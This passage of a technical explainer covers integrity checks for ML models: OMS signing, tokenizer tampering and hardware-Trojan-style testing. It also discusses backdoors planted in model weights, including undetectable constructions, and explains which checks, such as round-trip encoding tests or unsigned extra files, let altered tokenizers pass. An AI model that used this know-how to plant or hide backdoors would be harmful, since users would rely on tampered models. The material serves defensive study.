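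Calculating a hash need not slow down a download. In Kliukovkin's measurements, a 140 GB model took 2,220 seconds to download, and hashing it during the download made no measurable difference. Hashing it afterwards added 53% to the time, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and verify very large models at every stage of their life. That may be true when hashing can't be done during a download, but it hardly matters for a tokenizer, because an 11.4 MB file takes about a tenth of a second at the speed of Kliukovkin's separate pass.

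A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists what went into a product. CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, has a version for machine learning. ralphbean discusses how to combine three records that serve different purposes: a signature helps establish that the files are authentic and unaltered, a provenance statement describes how someone built the model, and an inventory names the model's components, including the models and datasets it derives from.

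A user can look up in an inventory which tokenizer and version a derived model should contain, and therefore which trusted copy to fetch. If someone later discovers a tampered tokenizer, a company with good inventories can also find every product that uses it. However, an inventory doesn't detect tampering by itself, and its author can leave things out.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies this to a whole model at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced the format in June 2025, and its reference tool signs a model in three steps:

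1. Calculate a hash for every file in the model's folder.
2. Write the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest and save it, with the signature, in a separate file.

The manifest covers the tokenizer as well as the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets among the files a manifest can include. For a model packaged like Qwen3-8B, tokenizer.json, vocab.json and merges.txt would each have a line, and the lines for the weight files would cover the embedding table. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool leaves out only the bookkeeping files of git, the version-control system that Hugging Face uses.

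*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature should cover all of a model's files. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures. They could also end up with a genuine tokenizer from one release and the weights from another, and both signatures would still be valid. Checking the files against a single signed manifest would catch this mismatch.

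Publishers can also leave some files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments that sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people treat as freely editable text. An attacker can alter those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package would prevent this, but the paper reports that open model platforms rarely do so.

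The user's side of the process also has three steps:

1. Check that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer.
2. Calculate the hashes of the files on disk.
3. Compare them with the hashes in the manifest.

If someone has swapped the token IDs of "warm" and "cold" in the vocabulary, the last step fails and identifies tokenizer.json as the altered file. The step also fails if someone has overwritten an embedding row, but it identifies only the weight file that changed, because the tool can hash files or sections of files but not yet individual matrices. The user then needs a trusted copy of that file to find the row.

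The user has to supply the identity of the expected signer, because anyone can sign a model. In *Signature verification*, IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect an IBM email address. A user who takes the expected identity from a re-uploader's page learns only that the re-uploader signed that copy.

A verifier also has to decide whether to accept files that are not in the manifest. NVIDIA's *signing agent skills* uses the same verification tool for packages of instructions for AI agents. It advises against using the tool's option to ignore unsigned extra files in production releases without a documented reason. The same caution makes sense for tokenizers, because the user's software determines which of several tokenizer files it uses, and that could be an unsigned one.

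### What a valid signature does not establish

Kliukovkin writes that a signature "verifies provenance, not intent". It also doesn't show that the files are the right ones. An attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older version that the publisher also signed, such as one whose tokenizer has a splitting error that the publisher has since corrected. A different model from the same publisher would also pass. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to include the model's name and, where possible, its version, but leaves open how a user can be sure of having the newest one.

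The attacker can also delete the signature. If the user's software loads unsigned models, this bypasses the check without breaking any cryptography. Kliukovkin's design does not start the model if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. It also has a more lenient mode that only prints a warning. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no guarantee and should be used only temporarily, while a company introduces signing.

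CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised platform altering a model. That is true only for users who verify the signature, know who should have signed the model, and reject unsigned models.

Checking a signature cannot detect changes made to the files afterwards. CoSAI recommends checking them again immediately before the program loads them. Kliukovkin concedes that another program with access to the same storage could still change a file between that check and the loading. The remedy is to restrict access to the storage, which is part of server administration rather than signing.

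### Signatures on converted models

Most people who run models on their own computers use converted files, which the publisher's signature does not cover. The person who converted the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai explain that this is not enough, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file. The signature shows who made the file but does not show whether the conversion is faithful.

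A user could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None included enough information about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it reliably, and only 19 listed the llama.cpp release the uploader had used. For up to 148 repositories, the original weights and any data used to guide the rounding were available, and only the record of the software and its settings was missing.

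The zero reflects what uploaders disclose, and fuller information can make reproduction possible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose uploader, bartowski, discloses more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. They then added two details missing from the descriptions: the precision used for each matrix, which they read from the converted files themselves, and a setting of the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. With these details, seven of the eight files they produced on a standard PC processor had exactly the same weights as the uploader's.

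These seven matches are good evidence about the embedding table but not about the tokenizer. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, and they started from the uploader's full-precision GGUF file. If the uploader had altered the token list in that file, the weights would still match. For one other repository, Liu and Tsai also converted the original publisher's model to GGUF themselves and got exactly the same full-precision file.

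Where an exact match is impossible, they tried a statistical comparison, which has to tolerate the differences that legitimate software produces. Changes scattered evenly over up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among those differences. A single embedding row of Qwen3-8B contains about 1/4,000 as many weights. In their test, the comparison missed a deliberate edit to the embedding table, so they recommend relying on exact reproduction. They propose that converters publish a signed record of every input and setting so that others can repeat the conversion.

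### How many models are signed, and who checks

Nobody appears to have published a count of models with OMS signatures, or of users who verify them. The nearest figures are older and concern a different kind of signature. Git lets anyone enter any name as the author of a commit, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns, so the platform allows authors to sign their commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports how many did so in 2023, and compares them with Maven Central, the main source of packages for the Java programming language:

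| | Hugging Face | Maven Central |
|---|---|---|
| Is signing compulsory? | No | Yes, since 2005 |
| Items counted | 2.02 million commits | 1.55 million files |
| Signed | About 1,240, or 0.06% | 97.1% |
| Valid, among those signed | 296, or 23.9% | 72.9% |

About one Hugging Face commit in 6,800 had a valid signature. This count covers only openly accessible models with at least five commits, but nothing suggests that the rest did better. Nearly everyone signs on Maven because the platform requires it, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys.

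Users can't easily check Hugging Face's commit signatures themselves, because the platform doesn't offer other people's public keys. A user learned this in a discussion on the platform's forum, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, after the website and a check on their own computer gave different results for the same commit. In practice, users have to trust the website's "verified" label, which doesn't help if they doubt the website itself.

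OMS has made more progress with a few large publishers. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data science platform, that signs models automatically on upload. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. As of 2026, some publishers use the format, but a typical download from an open platform has no signature, and a typical program would not check for one.

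NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, which have both demonstrated tokenizer tampering, recommend further precautions. NVIDIA advises developers to keep strict track of tokenizer versions and audit them, especially when the tokenizer comes from someone else's model. Divyanshu, writing for HiddenLayer, advises inspecting every file that comes with a model and signing the package as a whole. NVIDIA distributes signed models, HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, and employees of both helped write the OMS format. HiddenLayer also presents scanning as a necessary complement to signing, a claim that serves its commercial interest. Following the advice about versions and signatures doesn't require buying anything, since the OMS tool is free and an exact comparison needs only a hash. The case for scanning is harder to judge, because neither company reports how often a scanner detects an altered vocabulary when it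 has no trusted copy to compare against.

### Trusting the key holder

A common objection to signing is that it only moves trust from the file to the key holder. A thief who obtains the publisher's private key can sign a tampered tokenizer, and every user's check will succeed. Sigstore, the project behind the OMS tool, lets publishers sign without a permanent key. The signer logs in with an account at a company such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a certificate that soon expires. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who takes over the account can still sign as the publisher.

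An employee could also alter the tokenizer before the publisher signs it, and the altered version would then carry a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing the files as soon as they exist and again at publication, so that any change in between can be detected.

Signing still makes later alteration detectable, because a re-uploader, a platform or an intruder on the user's machine cannot change even one vocabulary entry without invalidating the publisher's signature. Users have to trust the publisher's signing process, but they don't have to trust everyone who handles the files afterwards, which for a popular model may be many parties.

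Signing with a stolen identity can also leave evidence, because Sigstore records each signature made with its certificates in a public log from which entries can't be removed. A publisher that monitors the log can notice signatures it did not make, but in October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a tool to do this automatically. The log does not protect publishers who sign with an ordinary private key in this way.

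If the publisher is the attacker, a signature only prevents the publisher from plausibly blaming the tampering on someone else. CoSAI relies on this because users who catch a publisher making a false claim can stop trusting its other claims. But someone first has to discover that the tokenizer is malicious without a trusted copy to compare it with.

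## Testing for rare triggers in chips and in tokenizers

A user without a trusted copy can still run a tokenizer or model and look for wrong behaviour. Chip engineers test finished chips the same way, by applying inputs and checking the outputs against those the design should produce. Process variation hardly affects this test, because a sound chip gives the right 0s and 1s even if it is slightly fast or slow. The test finds a Trojan only if an input activates the trigger and the payload's effect reaches an output the tester can see.

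### How many random tests a trigger needs

A typical trigger fires when several signals take their rare values at the same time. If the signals are independent, the probability of this is the product of their separate probabilities, as Lyu and Mishra (2021) explain in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*. For example, if four such signals each take their rare value in one random test out of ten, the probability that all four do so in the same test is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

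Such a trigger fires once in 10,000 tests on average, but a tester who runs exactly 10,000 has only a 63% chance of seeing it fire. With a probability of p per test, the chance of at least one activation in T tests is

1 − (1 − p)^T

For a 95% chance, T must be about 3/p, which is 30,000 tests for the four signals. The table shows how T grows with more signals, each with probability 0.1. The last column assumes a million tests per second.

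| Signals in the trigger | Chance per test | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a millisecond |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 35 days |
| 16 | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 30,000 trillion | 950 years |

Real signals are seldom fully independent, because many share the same inputs, so the products are only a guide. Some rare values tend to occur together, and others exclude each other. Lyu and Mishra give an example of three signals in which any two can take their rare values together but all three cannot.

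Testers can't write a test for each possible trigger. A small benchmark circuit called c880 has 451 gates, and there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose four of them to form a trigger.

### Activating each rare signal many times

In 2009, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues proposed a statistical method in *MERO*, short for Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence. Instead of aiming at particular triggers, it makes every rare signal take its rare value many times, in the hope that the right ones will coincide. It works on a Trojan-free description of the circuit:

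1. Simulate the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and list the rare signals, meaning those that take one of their two values less often than a chosen threshold.
2. Count how many rare signals each random input sets to their rare values, and sort the inputs by this count.
3. Starting with the best input, flip its bits one at a time and keep each flip that raises the count.
4. Keep the resulting input as a test if it activates at least one rare signal that has not yet reached N activations.
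5. Stop when every rare signal has reached N.

Suppose the tests give one signal its rare value N = 1,000 times, and three other signals independently take theirs one time in ten. All four then take their rare values together once on average (1,000 × 0.1³). Doubling N doubles this average. A trigger with twelve such signals would fire only 0.00000001 times on average, so a larger N can't make up for many more signals.

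The repetition also helps against triggers that count events. If a Trojan fires after a three-bit counter goes through its eight states, the tests have to meet the counting condition at least eight times.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated eight benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 signals each. They set the threshold for rare signals at 0.2 and N at 1,000, and tried the tests on up to 100,000 randomly chosen Trojans per circuit. The table gives averages over the eight circuits. "Detected" means that the Trojan fired and its effect reached an output.

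| Tests | Number of tests | Detected, two-signal triggers | Activated, four-signal triggers | Detected, four-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing faults | Not given | 58% | 20% | 13% |
| Random inputs | 100,000 | 88% | 89% | 72% |
| MERO | 14,534 | 94% | 94% | 83% |

Ordinary factory tests are thus a poor defence against Trojans. MERO's average lead over random inputs on four-signal triggers comes from just two of the eight circuits, where it raised detection from 30 to 90% and from 38 to 68%. On the other six, random inputs detected slightly more Trojans on average, though they needed about eight times as many tests. MERO's clearest benefit is therefore that it needs about 85% fewer tests, which matters to a factory that has to run them on every chip.

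Random inputs did so well partly because the triggers were easy to activate. If four independent signals each take their trigger value with probability 0.2, all four do so together on average once in 625 tests, or 160 times in 100,000.

MERO works less well on harder triggers and larger circuits. Lyu and Mishra report a circuit in which the tests activated every rare signal at least 1,000 times but set off only 50.6% of the triggers. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra found that on an elliptic-curve cryptography module, MERO activated some rare signals far more often than necessary and never activated the rarest ones. The method improves random inputs by flipping single bits, so it may fail to activate a signal that needs a very particular input.

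### Choosing signals that can fire together

Later methods look for groups of rare signals that can all take their rare values in one test. Lyu and Mishra draw a graph in which a line joins two signals if some input can give both their rare values. Every pair of signals in a workable trigger must be joined, so Lyu and Mishra pick large groups in which every pair is joined. For each group, they use a logical constraint solver to find an input that gives all the signals their rare values. That input tests every trigger that uses only signals from the group.

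Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *DETERRENT*, trained a reinforcement learning program to choose the groups. They tested it on eight circuits, each with 100 random Trojans that had four-signal triggers. The largest was a small processor with 23,511 gates, where the methods differed most:

| Method | Number of tests | Triggers activated on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 25,000 | 0% |
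| Lyu and Mishra | 25,000 | 100% |
| Gohil and colleagues | 1,304 | 97% |

For MERO, Gohil and colleagues cite an earlier result of 0.2% on such a processor. They advertise an average 169-fold reduction in the number of tests, but this depends on two circuits for which their method needed only eight and six tests. For the others, the reduction ranged from 1-fold to 19-fold. Their published average coverage of 95.75% also leaves out four of the eight circuits, and the average over all eight is about 93%.

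These methods all require the circuit's design, which the buyer of a finished processor doesn't have. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the design of a different, openly published processor. The researchers run ordinary programs on it in simulation to find rare events, such as a division by zero or a memory access at an awkward address. A language model then writes short programs to cause these events and revises any that fail. Processors that use the same instruction set should share many of these events, so the programs can also test a processor whose design the buyer has never seen.

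They tried the programs on two more processors. Among events with a rarity score of 5% or less, the programs caused 253 out of 304 (83%) on the first processor and 86 out of 101 (85%) on the second. These figures are counts of potential triggers, not of implanted Trojans detected. On the second processor, all 15 events the programs missed were among the rarest, where an attacker would be most likely to hide a trigger.

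No test generator covers every kind of trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues exclude analog triggers, which respond to a physical quantity rather than a combination of 0s and 1s. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) describe a published Trojan with an analog trigger that can escape both side-channel methods and functional tests. It is small, while side-channel methods work best against Trojans with many gates. It is also hard to set off, and functional tests work best against Trojans with simple triggers.

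### Counting the possible triggers in a vocabulary

Two of these difficulties disappear with a tokenizer. Its output is the list of token numbers, so any wrong number appears directly in the output. It also normally gives the same numbers for the same text, so a test needs to activate the trigger only once.

The tester still has to reach the altered entry. Ordinary text seldom includes a rare word, just as ordinary chip inputs seldom activate a rare signal. If the altered word makes up one token in a million, the tester needs about three million tokens of text for a 95% chance of including it, by the same formula as before.

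Testing each vocabulary entry in turn is faster than waiting for the trigger word to turn up. The table shows how many tests this takes for a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, about the size of Llama 3.1's, again assuming a million tests per second.

| What the tester tries | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 128,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| Every ordered pair of entries | 16.4 billion | 4.6 hours |
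| Every ordered series of three entries | 2,100 trillion | 66 years |

Only the first row applies to an altered vocabulary entry, because a vocabulary cannot encode further conditions. In hardware Trojan terms, the trigger is a single signal. Pairs and longer series matter when the tampering is in the merge rules, the chat template or the model's weights, because these can respond to combinations.

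All these tests require knowing the correct output. A chip tester gets it from the Trojan-free design. A tokenizer tester would normally get it from a trusted copy, but with a trusted copy, comparing the files directly is simpler.

### Reading the list instead of searching it

Engineers search for triggers in chips because the circuit is hard to read. In a vocabulary, each trigger is on the same line as its effect, so a reader can see all 128,000 possible triggers, including words that occur once in a billion tokens and entries that no tester would think to type.

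An attacker therefore gains little secrecy by choosing a rare word. Users are less likely to come across the altered entry by chance, but the entry is no harder to find in the file. In a chip, a rare trigger hides the Trojan from testers as well as users.

Reading the vocabulary file is also limited, because the line for "warm" shows the number 700 but not whether the model learned "warm" as 700.

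### Why testing every entry does not test every word

Many words consist of several tokens. Huang and colleagues list three examples from a BERT tokenizer:

| Word | Fragments | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | obama | 8112 |
| Pfizer | p, ##fi, ##zer | 1052, 8873, 6290 |
| U.S. | u, ., s, . | 1057, 1012, 1055, 1012 |

In the entry "##fi", the mark "##" means that the letters continue a word. A tester who types "fi" on its own doesn't reach this entry, because the tokenizer treats the letters as the start of a word. The tester has to put "fi" after the start of a longer word instead. Tokenizers like Qwen's raise a similar problem with spaces, because " token" with a leading space and "token" without one can be separate entries.

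Merge rules cause a more serious gap. Suppose a toy vocabulary has the entries t, h, e, th and he, and two merge rules, "t + h" followed by "h + e". The word "the" splits into th and e because the first rule uses up the "h". If someone reverses the two rules, the same word splits into t and he.

| Text | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| t | t | t |
| h | h | h |
| e | e | e |
| th | th | th |
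| he | he | he |
| the | th, e | t, he |

The vocabulary has not changed, and each of its five entries still produces its own number, so a tester who tries each entry alone finds nothing wrong. However, the model receives different tokens for "the". Testing pairs of entries would reveal the change, since "th" followed by "e" spells "the". A real vocabulary would require testing the 16.4 billion pairs in the earlier table, although one long text can cover many of them.

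### What encoding and decoding can prove

A common quick check is to convert a text to token numbers, convert them back, and see whether the result matches the original. This needs no trusted copy, but a match doesn't prove that the numbers are the ones the model was trained on.

Let E(x) be the token numbers of a text x, and let D be the step that turns numbers back into text. The round-trip check passes if D(E(x)) = x. If someone reassigns the numbers in the vocabulary by any rule R that gives each entry its own number, the altered tokenizer encodes the text as R(E(x)). To decode it, the tokenizer looks up the numbers in the same altered list, which reverses R before applying D, so the original text comes back. This holds for every text, so testing a longer sample doesn't reveal the change.

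Swapping two words is the smallest case of such a rule. At the other extreme, someone could shuffle the entire vocabulary, and the check would still pass even though the model would receive nonsense. The number of ways to assign 128,000 IDs to 128,000 entries has nearly 600,000 digits. All of these assignments pass the check, but only one matches the rows of the trained embedding table.

Altered merge rules can pass the check for a different reason. The check compares only the decoded text, and both "t" + "he" and "th" + "e" decode to "the".

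The check can detect some tampering. In NVIDIA's example, two words share one number, which can decode to only one text, so at least one of the words comes back wrong. The check can also raise false alarms. The BERT tokenizer in the table above converts capitals to lowercase, so "Obama" comes back as "obama" even without tampering.

Asking the model to repeat a word may not reveal that two token IDs have been swapped in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Suppose "warm" should have ID 500 and "cold" 700, and someone has exchanged them. When a user types "Repeat the word warm", the model receives token 700, which it learned as "cold". If it correctly repeats 700, the altered vocabulary converts the token back to "warm". Asking for the opposite of "warm" also produces the right answer. The model receives 700 and outputs 500, which it learned as "warm", and the vocabulary converts 500 to "cold".

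The error appears only when the question involves something outside the swapped pair. If asked whether ice feels warm or cold, the model would choose the token it learned as "cold", and the user would read that ice feels warm. Testing the model's behaviour can therefore detect a swap that encoding and decoding cannot, but only if the tester knows the answer to the question and that answer depends on the swapped word.

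### Testing whole models from the outside

Huang and colleagues discuss defences against their own attack in an appendix. One is for platforms to authenticate the people who publish models. Another is large-scale black-box testing, where platforms run many inputs through each uploaded model and look for suspicious outputs without examining its files. They consider this difficult because running the models is expensive and the tests give no formal guarantee of success. They leave it to future work and report no trial to support this assessment.

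In a rough calculation, the cost of testing appears to depend on who does it and what they look for. The calculation uses 100 tokens for each test question and its answer, at the price of $8 per million tokens that Verma and Zhang used.

| Test | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One question per vocabulary entry, one model | 12.8 million | About $100 |
| The same for the 447,457 fine-tuned models that Wang, Lan and colleagues counted | 5.7 trillion | About $46 million |
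| One question per ordered pair of entries, one model | 1.6 trillion | About $13 million |

A company could feasibly test each entry of a model it plans to use, but a platform would need a lot of compute to test every entry of every model it hosts. Most users could not feasibly test pairs of entries, even for a single model.

The lack of a guarantee is harder to overcome, because a model may answer correctly despite an altered word. Suppose each question misses an altered word one time in six, roughly the rate at which Huang and colleagues' word swaps failed on reviews. Asking three questions instead of one triples the cost, but if the misses are independent, all three will miss the word only one time in 216. As with repeated activation in MERO, repeated questions raise the chance of detection but never make it certain.

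Black-box testing also assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong answer. Many of the 128,000 entries are word fragments, punctuation or pieces of code, and it is hard to ask a question about these that has a clear answer.

### Triggers hidden in a model's weights

Nobody can read a trigger's condition from a model's weights the way they can read a line of a vocabulary. A tester who suspects an altered embedding row can still try every token, because the row takes effect only when its token is in the text. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a single-token trigger is also easy to block once someone has found it. Tokens that become harmful only after a tokenizer transplant would pass all these tests in the model they come from. Other triggers in the weights can respond to a combination of words, a style of writing or a calculation on the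 whole input.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some such triggers, no practical test can succeed. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

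They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They distinguish black-box testers, which can only choose inputs and observe outputs, from white-box testers, which can also see all the weights and the training data.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a black-box construction that uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, a hidden branch changes the answer. Otherwise, the altered classifier returns the original classifier's answer. Anyone who could find a triggering input without the signing key could also forge a signature.

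The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. This is unproven, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, even with access to the altered classifier's full description. This rules out an equivalent of MERO for such a trigger. The inspector might still notice that the classifier contains a signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

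Their white-box constructions hide the backdoor from someone who can see everything, but they cover much simpler models. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. For an input x, the network's answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

An honest trainer picks the lists of numbers g₁, g₂ and so on at random and learns only the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The attacker picks the g's from a different distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and can then follow the prescribed training method exactly. Adding the secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, changing the classifier's answer.

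To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use such problems to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for another type of network with one hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of a different statistical problem.

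The attacker activates the white-box backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The signature version lacks this weakness, because seeing even many triggering inputs does not help an observer produce a new one.

It is less clear how far the white-box result extends to current language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that both constructions are limited to one hidden layer, whereas Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. According to the same paper, researchers extended white-box backdoors to some language models in 2024, but only by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a very demanding cryptographic technique for making a program's inner workings unreadable. These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every backdoor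 in the weights is undetectable, and the single-row changes described earlier are far simpler.

Kaneko proves a result in the opposite direction for attackers who only supply training data. In this kind of attack, the model learns the trigger from examples labelled with the attacker's chosen answers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a trigger that is too complex for the defender to learn.

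Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it was a key designed to be hard to learn. The result doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that activate the trigger, and finding those is a tester's main problem.

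### Why a readable list cannot hide a trigger this way

A vocabulary can't contain a cryptographic trigger because it can't verify a signature. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues depend on a set of possible inputs too large to search, or on weights that look as random as untampered ones. A vocabulary of 128,000 readable lines meets neither condition. The merge rules can produce far more distinct results than there are rules, but they are also a finite list with no secret key.

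The proofs also concern a customer who has never had an honest version of the model. The bank receives one classifier from one company, and because honest training involves random choices, it cannot know what the weights should have been. If the bank had the honestly trained files and someone later altered them, the hashes of the two versions would differ, however well the signature check or the secret pattern hid the trigger. This kind of undetectability therefore protects a malicious publisher, but not someone who re-uploads an altered model to a victim who can obtain the original.

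## Detection without a trusted copy

If a model's publisher is malicious, users have no trusted original to compare against, and a chip buyer may also lack a trusted chip. Both can still try reference-free detection, which checks the chip or model itself for some regularity that it should have and that tampering would disturb.

### Comparing a chip with itself

In 2010, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed in *Self-Referencing* using one part of a chip as the reference for another. Process variation tends to affect neighbouring parts alike, so the ratio between their currents varies less from chip to chip than the currents themselves.

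The tester picks inputs that keep one part of the chip busy and the rest quiet, measures the supply current, and repeats this for each part. For two parts with currents I₁ and I₂, the method calculates

S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁

Suppose an adder draws 10 milliamps and the subtractor beside it draws 8, which makes S 0.2. On a chip with faster transistors, both might draw 10% more (11 and 8.8 milliamps), but S would still be 0.2. If a Trojan in the subtractor adds 0.4 milliamps to the original 8, S falls to 0.16. The tester calculates S for every pair of parts, so the results also show which part contains the Trojan.

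Du and colleagues simulated 500 sound and 500 altered copies of a 32-bit arithmetic unit. The method detected 94.1% of the altered copies and wrongly rejected 0.9% of the sound ones, although the Trojan took up less than 0.01% of the circuit and the voltage at which transistors switch on varied by up to 20%.

The method still needs golden chips or detailed simulations, because the tester has to know what S should be and how much it normally varies. The researchers tried it on ten real chips, two of which contained a Trojan. They set the threshold using the eight Trojan-free chips, then tested both Trojan chips and two Trojan-free ones, which must have been among the eight. The method classified all four correctly, but the two Trojan-free chips had helped to set the threshold, so the result is weak evidence about how often the method raises false alarms.

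Vaikuntapu and colleagues replaced the golden chips with simulations. They compared the delays of two signal paths that pass through the same types of gates, and detected 99 to 100% of Trojans in nine small simulated circuits, with at most 3% false alarms. To set the threshold, they used a trusted description of the circuit and the foundry's models of process variation. But the foundry is the suspect here, and it could overstate its process variation to raise the threshold enough to hide a Trojan. The method would also miss a Trojan that slowed both paths equally. The researchers consider this unlikely because an attacker would have to guess which paths the tester had paired.

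A chip can also serve as its own reference at different times. In *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*, Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2017) compare one chip's current in two time windows to find Trojans that respond to a sequence of rare events. A sound circuit that repeats the same operations from the same state should draw the same current both times, but a Trojan's counter may have advanced in between and changed the current.

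### Looking for unusual clusters of signals

Tahghigh and Salmani, two researchers at Howard University, published several methods in 2026 that use neither a golden chip nor the chip's design. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) assume that a Trojan changes a chip's electromagnetic (EM) signal when it fires. Recordings made while it is active should then form a separate cluster. Their method has four steps:

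1. Run the chip many times with different inputs and record the EM signal each time.
2. Turn each recording into a picture that shows how strong each frequency was at each moment.
3. Extract 512 features from each picture with an image-recognition network, and reduce them to a single number.
4. Fit one or more bell curves to these numbers to see whether they form more than one cluster.

The chip counts as suspicious if adding a second cluster improves the fit by at least 10 points on a standard scale that penalises extra clusters, and at least 20% of the recordings fall outside the largest cluster.

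The experiment used an AES encryption circuit on a configurable chip, first without a Trojan and then with each of four Trojans. The last column gives the distance between the two cluster centres in standard deviations.

| Circuit | Outside the largest cluster | Improvement in fit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 0% | −19 | 0 |
| Leaks the key, stays active once triggered | 49.5% | 2,760 | 10.5 |
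| Leaks the key, active in two periods | 39.7% | 3,251 | 10.3 |
| Turns off encryption for one particular input | 21.2% | 194 | 3.2 |
| Turns off encryption for several inputs | 35.2% | 135 | 3.0 |

The method classified all five circuits correctly, but the researchers knew the triggers and made sure each Trojan fired often. They expect a real Trojan to be active in only 2 to 5% of recordings. Their rule requires 20%, so it would classify such a chip as not suspicious.

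The test only narrowly detected the third Trojan. According to Tahghigh and Salmani, its trigger input occurred in 106 of 1,000 encryptions, or 10.6%, yet 21% of the recordings fell into the second cluster. About half of that cluster must therefore have come from encryptions in which the Trojan was inactive, and the circuit would have passed the test without those recordings.

The method also assumes that recordings from a Trojan-free chip form a single cluster. That held for one circuit performing one task, but a processor that switches between two kinds of work might well produce two clusters even without a Trojan.

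In two further papers, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) study Trojans that are always active and so never produce a separate group of recordings. Both papers count clusters within the signal itself, using time windows ranging from short to long. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, published in January, reports fewer clusters with a Trojan than without one, about three for medium-length windows. *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, published in March, tests a Trojan derived from the same public benchmark. With that Trojan, the count stayed near ten, the maximum the method allows, while the Trojan-free circuit seldom reached ten.

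Both papers argue that the cluster count matters less than whether it stays the same as the window length changes. But another Trojan in the March paper, a loop of gates that switches constantly, produced fewer clusters as the windows grew longer. The researchers could recognise each pattern as abnormal because they had also measured the same circuit without a Trojan. Someone with a single suspect chip would not know which pattern to expect.

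### Finding poorly trained tokens

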